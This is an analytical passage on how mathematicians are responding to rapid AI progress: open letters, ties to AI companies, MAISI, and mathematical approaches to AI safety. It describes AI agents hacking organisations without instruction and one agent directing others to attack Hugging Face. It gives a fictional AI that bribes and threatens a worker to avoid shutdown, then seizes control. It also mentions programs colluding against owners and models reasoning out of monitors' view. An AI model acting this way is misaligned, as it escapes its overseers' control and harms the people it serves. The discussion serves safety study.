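The Leiden group told policymakers, under the heading "Don't believe the hype", that technology companies had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do. It suggested consulting experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. The o3 score from December 2024 had already shown that a company's published score might not be for the model it sold to the public.

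However, a policymaker who discounted the companies' claims in the six months after the declaration would have badly underestimated AI. That summer OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, including the first example of a non-sofic group, a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finite sets cannot closely approximate. Another problem concerned Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of points for which colouring all the lines between them must produce a given pattern in a single colour. If the pattern is a triangle, the number is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. OpenAI's model proved that one such number grows faster than exponentially as colours are added. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* quotes Gowers as saying he had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

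Gowers also noticed that the most celebrated AI results were nearly all counterexamples, in which a model finds one object that breaks a supposed rule. He did not think models were limited to these, and he was soon shown to be right when mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 November.

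The advice to consult mathematicians has held up better than the heading it appeared under. Experts had also underestimated the pace of AI progress, but they corrected themselves quickly and in public. In September, 42 mathematician Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society asked the Society to treat that pace as an emergency, so a minister who consulted mathematicians that month would have heard that the capabilities were real. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, wrote that mathematicians could see independently of the companies that there was reason to worry.

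Mathematicians can also explain what a list of solved problems leaves out. Calegari wrote that OpenAI's October papers had made very little progress on the main questions of the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory with other subjects. Policymakers need to know both that AI can solve famous problems and that such problems are only part of a subject, and they would learn little about the second point from a press release.

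### Working for AI companies

Many mathematicians have close ties to the companies that these statements criticise. Carina Hong, who had publicised the FrontierMath contributors' complaints, founded the start-up Axiom Math later in 2025. The number theorist Ken Ono left the University of Virginia to join her. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) mentions two more such companies, Harmonic and Math, Inc., and a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon agency whose grants divided mathematicians in the 1980s. It is hard to say how many people have moved, because some take leave from universities or work for companies part-time.

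The Leiden group recognised that mathematicians join AI companies because the companies offer high pay, powerful computers and interesting problems, while universities are short of money and young researchers struggle to find secure jobs. The NSA had attracted mathematicians for similar reasons, though AI companies let many of their employees publish under their own names. The declaration does not forbid taking such a job. The group asked mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect the declaration's values, and left them to judge whether an employer does.

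Other ties involve no salary. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free use of its best public models and early access to some new ones, usually a few days before their release, but had never paid him. Tao's collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign the Royal Society letter, which he supported. De Bie wants authors to disclose early access as well as money. This is sensible, because a researcher who gets a powerful model before others do may hesitate to criticise the company that provides it for fear of losing that advantage.

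If mathematicians refused all such ties, they would stay independent, but fewer of them would know what unreleased models could do. The members of AGMAI tried to avoid this choice by advising companies without taking their money. They still depended on OpenAI to tell them what its model had done.

### The profession or the public

The medallists' letter defends mathematicians' work and presents it as an early example of what other professions will face. It does not mention weapons or surveillance. AGMAI's recommendations are about publishing and understanding proofs. AHM cites the AI industry's "grave societal, environmental, and economic impacts" in its mission statement and says that members "strive not to be complicit". Yet according to AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), the three main topics for its working groups are teaching, hiring and journal policies. AHM's refusal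 to work for AI companies concerns the public most directly, because it withholds skills the companies want.

AMS members showed a similar preference in 1988, when more of them voted to protect mathematics from the effects of military funding than to oppose a missile shield. People usually agree more easily about their working conditions than about war. The Leiden group also had a practical reason to focus on research, since mathematicians run journals and departments, not armies or AI companies.

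Protecting the profession can still benefit everyone else. If AI companies published their models' failures, governments could judge the technology better, and rules on attribution would help other people whose work the companies use. But the profession's interests can conflict with the public's. Gowers pointed out that if AI made mathematics easy, it would be hard to justify resisting it just because a tiny fraction of the population enjoys doing mathematics the slow way. Patients and engineers might prefer to get the results sooner.

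He gave a better reason for preserving the profession. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the books would survive, but hardly anyone would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. The same could happen gradually if AI solved so many problems that young people no longer spent years learning mathematics. The public would then depend on AI companies' models for explanations of what the theorems meant, and few people could notice if the models were wrong.

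## Have mathematicians taken up catastrophic AI risk and safety work?

On 16 September 2026, five days after the Fields medallists complained about what AI companies were doing to mathematics, another group of mathematicians wrote to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, 42 of the society's Fellows and Foreign Members expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it meant for civilisation.

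### The letter to the Royal Society

The signatories based their alarm on what they had seen in their own subject. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports their statement that in three months the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research problems. Three months is slightly too short, because an OpenAI model had already settled a well-known geometry problem in May, but the same progress over four months is about as worrying.

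News outlets had already reported AI executives' warnings of a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of a somewhat broader disaster at 5 per cent.

The mathematicians wanted the Royal Society to declare an AI emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). According to Kovalenko's Ukrainian summary, *Matematyky govoryat pro nadzvychajnu zagrozu vid ShI* (2026), they also asked it to use its authority to press that assessment on the government and the media.

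None of the 42 signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. Green, who announced the letter, wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies. The rule against significant involvement made the signatories harder to dismiss in this way, but it excluded people who knew the newest models best, including Terence Tao, who supported the letter. The signatories had judged the models' mathematics for themselves, but their case still relied partly on the industry, because the 10 per cent figure came from the companies' executives.

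Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter within a day, and by November about 500 mathematicians had endorsed it in addition to the original 42. The Fields medallists' letter had collected nearly 8,000 endorsements in its first eleven days. This suggests that mathematicians were more willing to defend mathematics than to declare an emergency for humanity, though a letter addressed to a British academy may also have reached fewer people.

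The Society responded with a conference, "Mathematics in the age of AI", on 29 October. About 300 people attended at its London headquarters and another 700 took part online. Green and Jon Keating, both from Oxford, convened it to look for a "constructive path", and the programme also covered recent developments in number theory. Luckhurst doubted that a conference was what the signatories had in mind, and holding one commits a learned society to much less than declaring an emergency would.

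### What theorems can tell us about extinction

Mathematicians are well placed to judge how fast AI is improving. When a model proves something that specialists have failed to prove for decades, mathematicians can check the proof themselves, and they know how hard the problem was.

But the risk of extinction also depends on what AI systems would do with their abilities, who would control them and whether anyone could stop them. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will become far more capable than people at nearly everything, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it does. Leaving aside the danger from weaker systems, your overall estimate is 5 per cent. If a summer of new theorems raises the first figure to 90 per cent, the overall estimate rises to 9 per cent. Even if you became certain that AI would reach that level, the estimate would rise only to 10 per cent, because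 the theorems are not evidence about whether extinction would follow.

Fast progress could raise the second figure indirectly. If AI improves more quickly than the methods for controlling it, people will have less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. This is a good reason to worry about pace, but a proof about prime numbers doesn't show how quickly safety research is advancing, which you also need to know to judge how serious the problem is.

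AI's performance in mathematics may also lead people to overestimate what it can do in other fields. Companies can train models on computer-checked proofs, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable check on whether a model has negotiated a treaty or run a hospital well.

Incidents outside mathematics provide better evidence about control of AI. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that another AI agent, not a human, gave them this goal. Mathematicians are no better placed than other scientists to judge how alarming that is.

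### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto acted on his fears before the Royal Society letter. At a press conference after he won the Fields Medal in July 2026, he announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026).

He had two reasons for the move, Gowers (2026) recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He saw little future for the kind of mathematical research he liked, and he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. The first reason makes his move weaker evidence of how worried he was, because someone who expects to lose his research anyway gives up less by leaving it.

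The German science magazine Spektrum reported harsh criticism of Tsimerman's decision. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, wrote that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", implying that Tsimerman's talent would be wasted at OpenAI. But if Tsimerman was right about the future of research, he would soon have had little use for that talent in number theory either.

In early September Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and where he is scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it started with $10 million from Coefficient Giving. The funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The sum is two and a half times what the NSA budgeted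 for its mathematics grants in 2015.

MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. It will include seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman wants to find a way to tell from the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

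He treats the work as a race, so the institute will sometimes publish lecture notes or blog posts without waiting for peer review. He said it would be "thrilled to be scooped". Publishing this way makes sense if time is short, but a mistake in a safety argument could be dangerous if a company relied on it.

MAISI is not affiliated with OpenAI or any other company, and its initial funding came from elsewhere. But neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant says whether Tsimerman would keep his job at OpenAI while directing MAISI's research. If he does, he will have a conflict of interest whenever the institute studies OpenAI's models, and the Royal Society signatories' rule would have barred him from signing their letter.

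### Five classes of extinction

A year before the medal, Tsimerman co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) in response to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. The paper sorts every such event by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and gives one fictional scenario for each class.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
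| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Farmland is worth more covered in solar panels, and most people starve. |
| States | Rival countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically. Each response crosses another red line, until the war is global. |
| Institutions | A robotics company under attack from governments spreads a deadly germ and offers its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails. |
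| Individuals | People who want humanity to end rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds, with AI assistants, until they have removed every flaw. |
| AI | An AI that runs a social media service wants to avoid being switched off. It bribes and frightens a worker into handing over a more powerful system, and the two seize control. They later use the remaining humans as raw material. |

A killing counts as intentional even if the killers meant to destroy only some people and the rest died as a result. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the first one on the list. The classes therefore cover every possibility without overlapping, but this is true by definition, so we can't infer from it how likely any of them is.

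The scenarios are not forecasts either. If a scenario needs ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only an 11 per cent chance of happening. But the kind of outcome it illustrates can be much more likely, because many other scenarios end the same way.

The classification is most useful for showing how much of the problem a technical solution would leave unsolved. If mathematicians found a way to guarantee that an AI system obeys its owner, that would deal with most of the last class, but it would also give terrorists and hostile governments more reliable weapons. It would do little about the first class, in which nobody gives an order to kill. Levine considers a slower version of that outcome one of the most alarming risks, in which companies and armies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, and institutions that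 run with few humans may stop serving human interests.

Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions. They argue that preventing these events requires someone to have the power to do so, and that who should have that power is a political question.

### Working inside a company or outside

Tsimerman told the *Toronto Star* that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning laboratory. The main argument for this is that an employee might see warning signs earlier than outsiders do and object before a release. In the weeks around his announcement, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal agents had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions to do so, and outsiders could study these events only after the companies disclosed them.

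Employees can also press for outside limits on their own industry. That July, Tsimerman welcomed an open letter in which staff at leading AI companies called on the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development.

A famous mathematician who joins an AI company also lends it his approval, though he may have no say over what it releases. The company can keep his findings secret. If his research makes a model easier to control, it may also make the model easier to sell, and so help pay for a more dangerous successor.

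People who join for a good reason can also find it hard to leave when the reason disappears. Nearly all the physicists at Los Alamos stayed after it became clear that Germany had no bomb. So Chiodo's advice to prepare before any order comes applies to safety researchers too. Before they start, they could work out which company decisions would make them resign, and tell someone outside the company.

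The Association for Human Mathematics promises to withhold labour and advice from commercial AI companies, even for safety work. This is sensible if the company would release the same model anyway and mainly wants the mathematician's reputation, but it could be a serious mistake if the mathematician would have found a flaw that nobody else noticed.

Mathematicians who want to work on safety from outside have several options. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), an independent non-profit whose founders include cryptographers, aims to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition. Government funding is also available. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project and has put its total support for research on making AI follow human intentions at £27 million.

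Researchers funded by the Alignment Project are also only partly independent, since its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. They are freer than a backer's employees to publish bad news about its models, but may hesitate to do so if they plan to apply for a second grant.

The choice should depend partly on the work. A mathematician studying idealised agents doesn't need access to a secret model, but one investigating why a particular new model deceives its users probably does. Someone who wants to persuade a government to stop the model's release needs the public's trust, which would be harder to earn on a salary from a rival company.

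### How Gowers came to the question

Timothy Gowers, who signed neither the Leiden Declaration nor the medallists' letter, has explained why he avoided the subject of extinction. He had always worried more about climate change, although he knew that many intelligent people disagreed. He writes that part of him was "actively resisting" thinking harder about AI, because he might have to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Years earlier, he had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

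Gowers did not depend on military grants, work in secret or need a job at an AI company, which are the usual explanations for mathematicians' silence. He recalls avoiding the question because he was afraid of what the answer would require of him. One person's memory of his own motives cannot show how common the reaction is, but another mathematician, Xiaoyu He, has noticed something similar in colleagues. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, quotes his remark that mathematicians cope with heavy things by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles".

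In January 2025, before he took the risk seriously, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The conversation was never released. Gowers thinks this is probably because he offered little beyond the first arguments that occur to a newcomer. His main argument was that AI could not want to kill us unless it could want things at all, and it was not clear that it could.

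Levine argues against this sort of objection that a chess program doesn't need feelings to pursue checkmate, and that treating it as if it had that goal is the best way to predict its moves. If an AI system reliably acts as if it wants to stay switched on, people who try to switch it off will face the same problem whether or not it really wants anything.

Gowers changed course when Tsimerman asked him to join MAISI's scientific advisory panel. He accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be and thought as many people as possible should be trying to work that out. Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had turned to AI safety, gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he read it within 24 hours. He still does not claim to know how large the risk is.

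He does think the risk is worth trying to reduce. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, they would save over eight million lives on average, since there are more than eight billion people. Nobody can measure whether they have done this, but even a reduction a thousand times smaller would save more than 8,000 lives on average. That makes the argument hard to refute, but it doesn't help anyone choose between proving theorems and campaigning for a treaty. The argument also assumes that the research lowers the risk, which may be false if the work mainly helps companies build stronger models sooner.

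### What the mathematics has achieved so far

In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". He thinks it can give the study of AI this kind of understanding, which the field lacks. Several lines of research have produced precise results, but under assumptions that today's AI systems don't meet.

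Levine begins with cooperation between programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each instead of 3.

The result can change if the players are computer programs that read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against an equally friendly program with one extra space in its code. Barász, Christiano and colleagues studied a better program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it.

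Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about what the other will do. This follows from a theorem by the logician Löb. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of S exists, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The axioms of arithmetic can prove that last sentence. Löb showed that whenever the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. As long as the axioms prove only true facts about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

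Critch later showed that a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length also cooperates with a copy of itself, if the limit is high enough. In September, Levine still listed how high the limit must be as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof checker Lean to verify cooperation between pairs of such programs.

A company could not apply these results directly to a large AI model, because nobody can yet read such a model's billions of numbers as reasons. Levine also warns that programs able to understand each other this well could collude against their owners.

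Another line of research tries to infer what an AI agent believes from what it does. Suppose a medical agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works only on patients with a certain hidden condition, and treatment B only on patients without it. Researchers vary the share of patients who have the condition and tell the agent the share each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 40 per cent, the two treatments must look equally good to it at that point:

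0.4 × (A's success rate) = 0.6 × (B's success rate)

The agent is therefore acting as if A works 1.5 times as often on A's patients as B does on B's patients. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all decision problems of a certain simple kind, enough experiments like this reveal the agent's whole picture of what causes what in the part of the world that affects its score. The result requires the agent to perform well in every experiment, and the picture becomes less accurate the further the agent's choices fall short of the best ones.

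Their theorem also requires the researchers to know the agent's goal, which is often what a safety researcher most wants to find out. Behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the beliefs. A drone that drops a pizza on a motorway may have a wrong map or may be trying to cause a crash, and it could behave identically in both cases. To tell which is true, researchers need further assumptions or a way to look inside the system. For now they often read the reasoning that a model writes down, as investigators did after the Hugging Face attack, but newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything.

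The most ambitious aim is to prove that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, proposed doing this by combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world in which the AI would act. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, took up the idea, and its *Safeguarded AI* programme is now building an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents produce software that comes with a proof of its correctness. This would be valuable because AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. But proving that software is correct is easier than proving that a highly capable AI will do no harm in the world.

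Any proof of safety also depends on the choice of what to prove. Levine imagines a tool that finds a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A similar gap between the intended goal and the formal one can cause harm in a system that recommends videos. If the company wants to benefit viewers but measures benefit by the time they spend watching, the system can meet its target by making them angry or addicted. Mathematicians can help expose this gap, but they can't prove what a good life for the viewer would be.

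### Doubts about what mathematicians can add

Some of the people who most want mathematicians to work on safety are modest about what that work would achieve. Tsimerman accepts that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably have a far bigger effect than better theory, especially in the short term. Levine writes that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest path may be not to build superhuman systems. A mathematician who agrees with them could reasonably lobby for a treaty instead of working on theory.

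Xiaoyu He makes a stronger case for mathematicians' influence. He argues that AI research is speeding up partly because AI has become better at mathematics, that universities train many of the people AI companies hire, and that many open problems in safety are mathematical. The first two points mean that mathematicians have influence even if they never prove a theorem about safety, because they can choose whether to help train AI models and what to teach. But he also reports that he and dozens of other mathematicians have been telling AI models to solve as many open problems as they can and never give up. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* repeats his complaint that mathematicians forget the larger danger, but then discusses only AI's effects on mathematics.

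Mathematicians' interest in AI safety was growing before the summer of 2026. In late 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme of nearly six weeks based on the observation that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start. Levine tries to provide one by ending each section of the survey with an open problem that requires no experience of AI safety.

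The mathematics profession as a whole has been slower to make safety a priority. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to plan for research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists five working groups, none of them on safety. The sixth of its seven main recommendations is for partnerships with industry and government to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. The other six are about how mathematicians work, publish and train their successors.
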